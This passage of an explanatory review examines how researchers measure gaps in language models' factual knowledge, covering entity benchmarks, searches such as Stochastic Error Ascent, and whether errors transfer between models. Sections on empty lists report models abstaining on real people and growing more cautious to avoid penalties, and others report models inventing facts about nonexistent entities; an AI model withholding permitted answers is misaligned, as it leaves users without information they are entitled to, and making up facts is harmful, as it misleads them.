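| Location | 0.318 | 0.256 | 0.085 |
| Artifact | 0.310 | 0.279 | 0.079 |
| Plant | 0.273 | 0.301 | 0.062 |
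| Person | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.042 |

All three models had their highest F1 on events and their lowest on people. The order of the other categories varied by model, with animals ranking third for DeepSeek V3.2 but sixth for GPT-5.4.

A separate test grouped entities by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4's recall was 34% for entities with fewer than 20 statements, 34% for those with 20 to 49, and 47% for those with 50 or more. DeepSeek's was 35%, 37% and 47%. Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 9% in all three groups.

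For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, recall varied about twice as much between domains as between levels of popularity. GPT-5.4's recall ranged from 13.5% for people to 39.6% for events. This is evidence against the idea that gaps in a model's knowledge depend more on rarity than on subject, but it is not conclusive. Results will usually vary more across ten domains than across three popularity levels, the two tests used different judging models, and the events may have been better known than the people. The benchmark also excludes the most obscure entities, because it only includes those with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

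### Does an empty list mean ignorance?

GPT-5.4's low score for people came from low recall. Its precision on people was 69%, higher than its 58% on events. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 entities in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that the model may be deliberately abstaining, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to discuss people.

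GPT-5.4's recall for people rises from 13.5% to about 20% (13.5/0.68) if we count only the 68 people whose lists weren't empty, because each entity counts equally toward recall and an empty list has a recall of zero. Its recall for plants was 17%, and the same correction could raise that to at most 20%. The empty lists could explain why recall was lower for people than for plants, but not why it was so much lower than for events.

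For DeepSeek, ignorance is a more likely explanation than caution. The sources supported only 29% of its statements about people, its lowest precision in any domain. Caution would normally reduce the number of statements a model makes rather than the share that sources support. Giordano and Razniewski do not report how many empty lists DeepSeek or Llama returned for people.

A model that returns no statements about an entity may still know something about it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 entities at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. At high effort, it also listed 23 statements per entity instead of 11, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so it must have had much of this knowledge at low effort too. However, its precision fell from 71% to 54% at high effort, which suggests that it was also guessing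 more.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern from one version to the next. In an earlier test on 200 entities, F1 fell from 0.453 for GPT-5.1 to 0.284 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 0.507 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine OpenAI models tested, at 86%, but its recall was only 17%. The drop in F1 is more likely to have come from OpenAI making the model more cautious than from a large loss of knowledge. Badhe and colleagues describe how training on human ratings can cause such caution, because a model that hedges or abstains on obscure questions avoids the penalty for a wrong answer.

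A direct test would be to ask GPT-5.4 multiple-choice questions about the 32 people. A score well above chance would show that it had knowledge it did not report, while a score no better than chance would mean that it probably left the lists empty because it lacked the knowledge. Any benchmark that counts abstentions by subject, including AA-Omniscience, has the same problem, because developers may train models to be more cautious in some subjects than in others.

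### Entities that do not exist

Giordano and Razniewski also made a list of 100 entities that do not exist. Some have plausible names, such as the Valdora Strait, and others have absurd ones, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. The right response for each entity is an empty list.

| Model | Entities it described | Statements | Statements per entity described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
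| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

Llama made up facts about the most entities, but DeepSeek made up far more facts about each one. The number of statements is a rough measure, because the prompt asks for at least one statement of what kind of thing a named entity is, so "The Valdora Strait is a strait" would count as an invention.

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78% of the invented entities, 32% of the real people, and no more than 16% of the entities in any other domain. Its abstentions therefore help distinguish real entities from invented ones, but it also abstains on some real people.

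### Web presence and knowledge of languages

Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) examined rarity within one field, the structure of languages, in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*. They turned a database compiled by linguists into multiple-choice questions about 192 features of 2,660 languages, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, well below the 53.9% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer for each feature.

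The features belong to 12 linguistic domains, such as vocabulary, word order and phonology (the sounds of a language). To estimate how much the web contains about each domain, Arčon and colleagues searched Google for each feature's name, averaged the number of results for each domain and took the logarithm. They left out three domains with only one or two features. Across the other nine, GPT-4o tended to be more accurate in domains with more search results (correlation 0.715).

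A correlation based on nine points is very uncertain. The usual approximation converts the correlation $r$ to $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With $n=9$, the standard error is 0.41, which gives these intervals:

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.715 | 0.10 to 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.571 | −0.15 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 | −0.64 to 0.69 |

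GPT-4o's correlation could be anything from very weak to almost perfect, and one unusual domain could change it considerably. The intervals overlap too much to show that Llama differs from the other two. Even if the correlation is real, it may not be due to web presence, because guessing is easier in some domains than in others. Questions about verbs, for example, have about four options on average, while those about word order have more than seven.

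The results for individual languages are stronger evidence. In a sample of 100 languages chosen for diversity, accuracy rose with the amount of digital material available in the language. The rank correlation was 0.734 for GPT-4o, 0.710 for Llama and 0.598 for Gemma. A sample of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.81 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o correctly answered 70% of the questions about English and 25% of those about Maricopa, a Native American language.

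This comparison resembles ComparisonQA, because it asks the same questions about well-documented and poorly documented languages. It also has a similar weakness, because a model that guessed that every language works like English would do better on languages that resemble English, as many of the best-documented ones do. Similarity to English was the third-best predictor of accuracy, after the size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of data in the language.

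### PRISM: choosing risky domains in advance

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used public data to predict, before testing any model, which domains models would know least about. Stochastic Error Ascent instead searches Wikipedia for questions that a particular model gets wrong. PRISM contains 9,448 questions covering several kinds of error, but the domain scores apply only to those about fictional things.

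For each candidate domain, Wu and colleagues collected a set of items from Wikidata and calculated three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- *Exposure gap* ($G$) is higher when fewer of the items appear in large public collections of training text.
- *Update speed* ($V$) is higher when people have recently edited the items' Wikidata entries more often.
- *Language spread* ($L$) is higher when coverage is concentrated in fewer languages. It is 0 if coverage is equal in all the main languages and 1 if it is all in one.

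The total risk score is

$$S=0.354\,G+0.337\,V+0.309\,L$$

The formula gives a score more weight if it varies more between domains and overlaps less with the other two. A domain with $G=0.8$, $V=0.3$ and $L=0.7$ would get a combined score of 0.60, while one with $G=0.3$, $V=0.9$ and $L=0.4$ would get 0.53. Wu and colleagues chose the 12 highest-scoring domains, which include awards, festivals, universities and phones.

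The weights do not depend on any model's errors, so the total is a prediction that still needs testing. The results in PRISM do not test it well. Its 410 questions in these domains are about invented things, so they measure whether a model recognizes that it lacks an answer, not whether it knows fewer real facts about festivals than about, say, rivers. The results also include no low-risk domains for comparison, and most models scored close to 100% in all 12 domains, which leaves little variation to explain.

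Llama 4 Scout scored 100% in 11 of PRISM's 12 fictional domains and 97% in the other, but in Beyond Questions it made up facts about 91 of Giordano and Razniewski's 100 invented entities. The two tests used different entities and prompts. Wu and colleagues showed the models example questions first, while Giordano and Razniewski asked for a list of facts and said the list could be long. A model that scores well on invented entities in one test may therefore still make up facts when it is asked about them in a different way.

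## Stochastic Error Ascent: searching Wikipedia for what a model gets wrong

Stochastic Error Ascent (SEA) chooses its questions during the test, whereas PRISM chooses its domains before any model has answered a question. When the target model does badly on questions about one Wikipedia paragraph, SEA finds similar paragraphs and tests the model on those next. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used SEA to search for factual errors in eight models. SEA finds errors faster than random questioning, but it is a much weaker guide to which subjects a model knows least about, because the search determines which subjects it tests.

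### A search under a budget

Song and colleagues' copy of English Wikipedia contains 7.1 million articles and 28.8 million paragraphs. Writing 25 questions about each paragraph would produce 720 million questions, far too many to ask a commercial model. A benchmark of a few thousand randomly sampled questions can estimate overall accuracy, but it will have few or no questions about most narrow subjects.

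SEA therefore treats the test as an optimization problem. Let $K$ be the full collection of paragraphs, $S$ a subset of it, and $g(S)$ the questions written from that subset. Each question $x$ has a reference answer $y$, and the target model's answer is $f(x)$. The model's error on the subset is

$$T_S=\frac{1}{|g(S)|}\sum_{(x,y)\in g(S)}\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $T_S$ is just the share of questions the model gets wrong. The goal is to find the subset with the highest error whose questions cost less than a budget $C$, which can be a sum of money or a number of queries:

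$$\max_{S\subset K}\;T_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{cost}(S)<C$$

A single paragraph on which the model failed every question would technically be a perfect solution, because $T_S$ is an average rather than a count. In practice, SEA adds a new batch of paragraphs in every round, and Song and colleagues judge it by both the number of errors it collects and the error rate.

### The algorithm

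1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random, spread over Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from each paragraph, with four options each, and reword them so that a failure doesn't depend on one phrasing. The standard setting is 25 questions per paragraph.
3. Put the questions to the target model, which sees the topic but not the paragraph. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, mark the paragraph as a *source error* and remove it from the collection, so that the search cannot return to it.
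4. Find the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error, and pick 40 of them at random as the next batch.
5. Link each source error to the new source errors that it led to, and drop those that are not leading to more failures.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The software measures similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Because comparing every source error with 28.8 million paragraphs would be slow, the software first compares the source errors with article summaries, then with the paragraphs of the closest articles.

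The links in step 5 form a graph in which every link runs from an earlier round to a later one. The descendants of a paragraph $p$, written $D(p)$, are all the paragraphs that can be reached from it by following links. Its cumulative error is their average error:

$$\pi(p)=\frac{1}{|D(p)|}\sum_{v\in D(p)}T_{\{v\}}$$

SEA stops searching near a paragraph $p$ if $\pi(p)$, the average error rate of its descendants, is below 0.5. As Song and colleagues define the graph, however, every descendant is itself a source error, with an error rate above 50%, so the average can never fall below the threshold. The rule can therefore remove only paragraphs that led to no new source errors. It would remove more if the average also counted similar paragraphs on which the model did well.

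Here is an invented example with four paragraphs per round and five questions per paragraph.

| Round | Paragraph | How SEA chose it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor-league baseball season | At random | 4 of 5 |
| 1 | A small railway station | At random | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | A French king | At random | 1 of 5 |
| 1 | Photosynthesis | At random | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | The baseball team's next season | Similar to the baseball season | 5 of 5 |
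| 2 | A pitcher's career statistics | Similar to the baseball season | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | A railway bridge | Similar to the station | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | A metro line | Similar to the station | 1 of 5 |

The paragraphs on the baseball season and the railway station become source errors after the first round. In the second round, both new baseball paragraphs pass the 50% threshold, but neither new railway paragraph does. SEA drops the station and, in the third round, searches for text similar to the three baseball paragraphs. The error rate has risen from 40% to 60%.

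Baseball now accounts for 13 of the 20 errors, and its share of the questions will keep growing. Baseball would look like the model's main weakness even if the model knew just as little about regional elections, because none of the first four paragraphs was about an election.

At the standard settings, each round has 40 × 25 = 1,000 questions, so 20 rounds use 20,000. These come from at most 800 paragraphs, or about 0.003% of the collection.

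### Comparison with AutoBencher

Song and colleagues compared SEA with two earlier methods. One of them, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), searches over topics instead of paragraphs. GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as important events in the Second World War, and writes 50 questions on each from Wikipedia articles that the target model cannot see. GPT-4 then receives the target model's accuracy on each topic and proposes five more, with instructions to aim for lower accuracy.

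After eight rounds, a formula selects the topic with the best combination of difficulty, spread between models, and novelty. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the topic and those predicted from existing benchmarks, so a topic scores well on novelty when a usually strong model does badly on it. One example was Fordism, an approach to mass production. Google's Gemini Pro ranked 16th on it, although its average rank on existing economics tests was sixth.

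On about 2,000 questions from each method, the eight models had an average error rate of 0.38 with SEA and 0.30 with AutoBencher. The largest gap Song and colleagues describe was for DeepSeek-V3, which had an error rate of 0.42 with SEA and 0.26 with AutoBencher.

This comparison is weaker evidence for the search than it seems. At the standard settings, 2,000 questions fill only two rounds, and the first is random. If the questions came from the start of the search, SEA used the model's errors to guide only one round.

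AutoBencher also uses only topics whose Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views, whereas SEA has no such limit. SEA's questions cover, for example, the year in which the scholar James B. Stump received a doctorate and the art space that showed Clare Kenny's "If I was a Rich Girl" in 2019. If Song and colleagues kept AutoBencher's filter, part of SEA's advantage comes from its more obscure questions, and many users would care less about errors on those questions.

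Song and colleagues also report that finding each error cost a ninth as much with SEA as with AutoBencher. SEA found only about 1.27 times as many errors per question, so if both figures come from the same comparison, each of its questions cost about a seventh as much. Most of the saving would then come from cheaper questions rather than better-aimed ones. AutoBencher writes 50 questions on every topic it considers, including topics it later discards.

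### Comparison with Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes the other method, which uses no reference text. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and writes code or instructions for scoring them. The software keeps a task only if it differs enough from earlier ones.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o failed one simple task that told it to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", because it left "dog" in place. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks valid, and the automatic scores mostly matched theirs but were slightly too generous.

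The results depend on the scientist model as well as the subject model. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist instead, it produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and interdisciplinary. A scientist model without reference texts is also poorly suited to finding gaps in factual knowledge, since it can reliably check only facts it has learned.

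According to Song and colleagues, SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery for the same budget, at 1/599 of the cost per error. These ratios mean little because the two methods count different things. SEA counts paragraphs on which the model failed more than half the questions, whereas Automated Capability Discovery counts failed tasks, each of which may be a whole type of puzzle. SEA also looks for paragraphs that resemble its earlier finds, while Automated Capability Discovery discards tasks that resemble its earlier ones.

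### Does following past errors help?

The best evidence that SEA's search method helps find errors comes from testing versions with parts removed. One version skipped the pruning rule, and another chose paragraphs at random. Both found fewer errors than the full method, and Song and colleagues judge that retrieval and pruning contributed about equally. The error rate also tended to rise from round to round for every model.

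A paragraph's text only roughly indicates whether the model will fail on it. Song and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, an older language model, to predict from a paragraph whether GPT-4o would answer at least half of its questions correctly. They used 4,402 paragraphs from a longer search. The better version was right 68% of the time. That may reflect no skill, because a classifier that always predicted a pass would do equally well if GPT-4o passed 68% of the paragraphs.

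### Finding errors and estimating how common they are

SEA selects paragraphs on which it predicts the model will fail, so its average error rate of 0.38 does not mean that the eight models would get 38% of questions about Wikipedia wrong.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions wrong on a difficult 2% of paragraphs and 10% wrong on the rest. Its true error rate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.4%. If a search draws half its paragraphs from the difficult 2%, the measured error rate will be 45%. Now suppose a second model has the same error rates on difficult and other paragraphs, but 10% of paragraphs are difficult for it, so its true error rate is 17%. If a search again draws half its paragraphs from the difficult ones, the measured rate will still be 45%, although the second model makes about one and a half times as many errors overall.

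Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation directly in *Evaluation-as-Search*. Their software searches for questions about meeting transcripts that an AI assistant answers inaccurately or incompletely. The assistant has the transcript, so this tests reading rather than memory. The software found failures in 7.1% of its questions when it used earlier results to guide the search, compared with 2.9% when it did not.

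The yield of a search can still help compare models that differ greatly. In the same study, the yield was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, the order one would expect from their general ability.

Estimating how common errors are requires a random sample. SEA's first batch is close to random, except that it gives the 13 categories roughly equal weight. However, it has only 40 paragraphs. If error rates vary between paragraphs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the batch's average has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points. Each category has only about three paragraphs, too few to estimate a subject's error rate reliably. Reweighting the later rounds would not solve the problem, because most paragraphs had no chance of being selected in them.

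*LLMpedia* (2026) shows how different the results from a random sample can be. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and the researchers checked a random 1,000. For the 567 subjects that Wikipedia also covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the model's claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. The 1.2% is not comparable with an error rate on questions, because GPT-5-mini chose which facts to state.

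### Were the questions fair?

Five college students checked 1,000 randomly chosen SEA questions against their source paragraphs and found that the paragraph supported the reference answer every time. Song and colleagues describe this as consistent with earlier results for AutoBencher. But Li and colleagues reported an error rate of about 5% for AutoBencher's questions, and about 7% in history and science. The perfect result could therefore also mean that the students were lenient.

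The students also had the source paragraph, which the target model did not. A question can match its source and still be unfair to someone who has not read it. For example, one question asks in which event a series by the photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok appeared, and the reference answer is African Photography Encounters. Artists often show a series more than once, so the question has a single right answer only if the series did not appear at any of the other three options. The paragraph may not be enough to establish that.

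Song and colleagues also retested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, this time including the relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o answered only 28.6% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that the model usually trusts its memory over the text it is given, but the low score is difficult to explain. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and a model as capable as GPT-4o should usually be able to find a fact in a short passage.

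Wrong reference answers are an unlikely cause if the students were careful. They found none in 1,000 questions, so probably no more than about 0.3% are wrong. Even if GPT-4o failed all of those, they would make up about 1% of its failures. The supplied text, the prompt or the scoring could still be the cause. The size of GPT-4o's apparent knowledge gap is also in some doubt until someone repeats this test, because that estimate came from the same questions and similar scoring.

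### How much the subject clusters show

To see where errors concentrate, Song and colleagues ran 20 rounds on six models, all starting from the same random paragraphs, without balancing categories. They used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together, and combined the results into ten topics. Six are about sport, including baseball, soccer and college football polls. The others are music, transport projects, dates, and towns and districts in Russia.

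| Model | Where it mainly failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Music |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Music |
| o1-mini | Music |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseball and transport projects |

The patterns for Qwen2.5 72B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output resembled each other. Song and colleagues describe the topics as mainly sports and health, although none of the ten is about health.

These clusters are weak evidence about the models' knowledge. Wikipedia has many articles on sports seasons, players and matches, so a random starting batch will contain a lot of them, and SEA will then retrieve more. All six searches also began from the same batch, and a different one might have led GPT-4o's search to Russian districts instead of music. Repeating the search from several starting batches would show which clusters keep appearing.

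The patterns also come from a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE. Each paragraph's embedding is a long list of numbers, and t-SNE tends to place paragraphs with similar embeddings close together. It can distort how large the groups look and how far apart they are. Song and colleagues did not run a clustering algorithm on the plot, so readers have to identify the groups by eye.

A language model also described the missing skill behind each error in a short phrase. These descriptions are guesses at the cause, because that model received the question, the source text and the wrong answer, but no information about how the target model arrived at the answer.

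*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to test whether a weak area is real. A language model describes the skill that each question in an existing benchmark requires, and the software groups similar skills into a tree, from broad branches to narrow ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of those that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved using trigonometry to analyze geometric figures.

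At each branch, a binomial test checks whether accuracy is too far below a chosen threshold to be explained by chance. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a model answers half of a branch's questions correctly. With 30 questions, a model whose true accuracy was 70% would score that low less than 2% of the time. With 10 questions, this would happen 15% of the time, so the branch would not count as weak.

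Testing many branches will still turn up some false weaknesses, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this. They do check the weak branches on questions that were not used to find them, and accuracy there was generally below the threshold too. The same check would work for SEA. To test whether GPT-4o is weak on music, one could draw new paragraphs at random from music and from other subjects, write questions in the same way, and compare the error rates. EvalTree can only find weaknesses in skills that the original benchmark covers.

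### A search of newer models

The eight models SEA tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the errors it found are weak evidence about current models. The SEA paper also tests each model on the questions found using the others, with mixed results. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a related search on 12 models, including newer ones such as Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

ProbeLLM addresses one clear weakness of SEA, which never samples at random again after its first batch and so tends to miss subjects that were absent from it. ProbeLLM alternates between writing variations on a question and proposing topics unlike those it has tried. To decide which earlier question to build on, it gives each one a score:

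$$\text{failure rate}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of follow-up questions already tried from that starting point, $N$ is the total across all the starting points being compared, and $\beta$ sets how much the search favors starting points it has rarely explored. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, one starting point has led to eight failures in ten tries, and another has led to one failure in two. Their scores are 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30 and 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so ProbeLLM next explores the second, even though its failure rate is lower.

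GPT-5.2 writes the questions and can use web search and Python to check the answers. Huang and colleagues consider such checks necessary because an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can look like a failure of the target model. When the search started from MMLU questions, the error rate was 36% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 86% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two older methods but not with SEA, so it is unclear whether ProbeLLM or SEA would find more errors for the same money.

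They then grouped the failures by kind of mistake as well as topic, using an algorithm that leaves out any failure that doesn't fit a group. For the five models with published figures, it left out 32% to 51% of the failures. Many of the errors a search finds may therefore be isolated mistakes rather than signs that the model is weak in a subject.

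## Do questions that defeat one model defeat another?

A search such as SEA produces a separate set of questions for each target model. Testing other models on each set shows whether it exposes weaknesses specific to its target or is mostly a collection of questions that are hard for every model.

"Transfer" between models can mean three things:

- *Shared hard items*: two models get the same questions wrong.
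- *Shared wrong answers*: when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.
- *Shared weak subjects*: both models have their lowest accuracy in the same subjects.

Two models can be weak in the same subjects, fail the same questions or give the same wrong answers, and evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. The models could each fail 40 of 100 music questions and 10 of 100 law questions, so music is the weak subject for both, but fail largely different music questions. They could fail the same question about the date of a treaty and give different years. They could also fail many of the same questions without sharing a weak subject, if each model's failures are spread evenly over all subjects.

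### Seven models on each other's questions

Song and colleagues tested each of seven models on the question sets that SEA had collected while searching for the other six models' errors. They left out DeepSeek-R1 because of its cost. The table shows each model's accuracy on three of the seven sets, its accuracy on its own set, and its average accuracy on the other six.

| Model | DeepSeek-V3's set | GPT-4o-mini's set | GPT-4o's set | Own set | Others' sets |
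|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48.2% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 53.7% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0% | 69.2% | 68.9% | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.7% | 62.8% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 56.6% |
| o1-mini | 35.1% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 60.3% | 58.6% | 60.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 71.9% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
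| Average | 48.3% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 55.9% |

On average, the models answered 53.1% of questions correctly on their own sets and 55.9% on the other models' sets. Strong models and hard sets do not distort this comparison, because each model and each set counts once in the first average and six times in the second.

The 2.8-point gap is small compared with other differences in the results. Average accuracy was about 16 points lower on DeepSeek-V3's set than on GPT-4o-mini's, and GPT-4o scored about 20 points higher than o1-mini on other models' sets. A set's general difficulty affected accuracy much more than whether SEA had aimed it at the model being tested.

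To know how much of the difficulty carries over, we also need the models' accuracy on random paragraphs. Song and colleagues plot the error for random paragraphs as a nearly flat curve but don't give its value. The closest substitute is the same seven models' accuracy on AutoBencher's questions, which was 70%. AutoBencher also looks for hard topics, so random paragraphs may be easier. If accuracy on random paragraphs is between 70% and 80%, a model's own set lowers its accuracy by 17 to 27 points, and another model's set lowers it by 14 to 24. Roughly 83% to 90% of the difficulty would then carry over.

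Some of this may be due to overlap between the sets. If all the searches started from the same paragraphs, as they did for the subject clusters, the sets share those paragraphs and any others that several searches reached later.

GPT-4o is the one clear exception. It scored highest on all six of the other models' sets but came fifth on its own. The five models other than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini averaged 63% on both of those models' sets, whereas GPT-4o scored 72% on GPT-4o-mini's set and 60% on its own. SEA may have found a weakness specific to GPT-4o, but a second table in the same paper casts doubt on this.

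### The correlation table

For each set, Song and colleagues also correlated every model's results with those of the model SEA had searched. Excluding one value, the correlations between different models range from 0.37 to 0.58 and average 0.47. If these correlations compare right and wrong answers to individual questions, and two models each answer 55% correctly, a correlation of 0.47 means that one model correctly answers 76% of the questions the other got right and 29% of those the other got wrong.

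The table is asymmetric because its two entries for each pair of models use different sets of questions. The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.917 on GPT-4o's set, but 0.423 on GPT-4o-mini's. If these correlations too describe individual questions, one model was right and the other wrong on 4% of the questions in GPT-4o's set and 27% of those in GPT-4o-mini's.

Song and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate GPT-4o, but that would not explain why the two behave almost identically on one set and not on another that is equally hard for the other models. A possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's answers were recorded by mistake as GPT-4o's on GPT-4o's own set. We would then expect nearly identical results and an accuracy close to GPT-4o-mini's, and the tables show both. This is a guess, but it matters because leaving out GPT-4o halves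 the average gap between a model's own set and the others', from 2.8 points to 1.4.

The caption above these tables also mistakenly says that higher accuracy means more challenging questions. Higher accuracy means easier questions, as the main text correctly states.

### Questions written to test a suspected weakness

SEA does not test any explanation for a model's failures. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, had a language model propose explanations and test them:

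1. The target model answers questions from an existing benchmark.
2. A second model, the evaluator, studies the right and wrong answers, and sometimes the target's written reasoning. It proposes a weakness and writes a new question to exploit it.
3. A judge model checks that the question is sound. The software keeps it if the target fails it and it differs enough from earlier ones.

The legal questions were about merger agreements, and OpenAI's o3-mini had particular trouble with questions that relied heavily on hypotheticals. Seeing the target's reasoning helped the evaluator write harder legal questions, but generally not harder questions about truthfulness. On the truthfulness questions, o3-mini tended to accept false claims that the question repeated, and GPT-4o confused past law with present law.

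The forecasting test measured whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives a 50% chance that a law will pass and a 40% chance that prices will fall if it does, it should give a 20% chance that both will happen. With Llama 3.1 70B as evaluator, the inconsistency score was 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama itself. With DeepSeek-R1 as evaluator, the scores were 0.62 and 0.71. Changing the evaluator changed the score by about 0.3, while changing the target changed it by less than 0.1, so scores from such a test depend at least as much on the evaluator's skill as on the target's weakness.

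Questions aimed at strong models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally also defeated weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B. The exception was o1-mini, which does well on most benchmarks. Forecasting questions aimed at it were easier for other models than questions aimed at much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a weak forecaster. If so, the pattern may still hold when strength is measured on the task in question.

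These tests use only around 50 questions per run, or about 60 for forecasting. With 50 questions, an error rate of 50% has a margin of about ±14 points. The selection also exaggerates the difference between the target and other models. The final set contains only questions the target failed, so the target's error rate is 100% by design, but some of those failures will have happened by chance. To measure transfer fairly, one would have to ask the target the same questions again.

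A faulty question can also make difficulty appear to transfer perfectly between models. In one example from the paper, a clause requires a company's statements to be true except for errors that would not seriously harm the company. The reference answer is that the statements must be accurate in all respects, "without regard to any exceptions", so a model that read the clause correctly would fail.

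### Are the same items hard?

There is strong evidence that models tend to miss the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 58% for Cohere's Command R to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on only about three questions and all wrong on none. Instead, they were all right on 95 and all wrong on five.

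A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because Gemini alone did better. If each model had average accuracy and their errors were independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The models' errors therefore overlap a great deal, though far from completely.

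Other kinds of question give similar results. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems, and all four got the same 172 items wrong. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many shared errors, which is no better than guessing.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average errors of two models on each item had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. The models erred in the same direction on the same quantities. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, too few to be the main cause of the correlation.

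Forecasts are harder to interpret because their errors depend on what happens as well as on the forecaster. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have identical errors even if they shared no gaps in knowledge.

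Questions that defeat a strong model do not always defeat a weaker one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The leading models were wrong on 11% of the pairs. If the open-weight models were wrong on 25%, including all of that 11%, the correlation would be about 0.61. The actual correlation of 0.07 is much closer to zero, the value expected if errors were unrelated, so most of the leading models' mistakes were not on pairs that are hard for everyone. This is evidence against extending Brown and colleagues' rule about strong and weak models to every kind of task.

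### Do models give the same wrong answers?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of published answers to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which uses MMLU, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

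Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of the models that miss a question choose the same tempting option, and the rest divide equally between the other two wrong options. Two models that both miss the question, but have nothing else in common, would then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 54% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from tempting wrong options.

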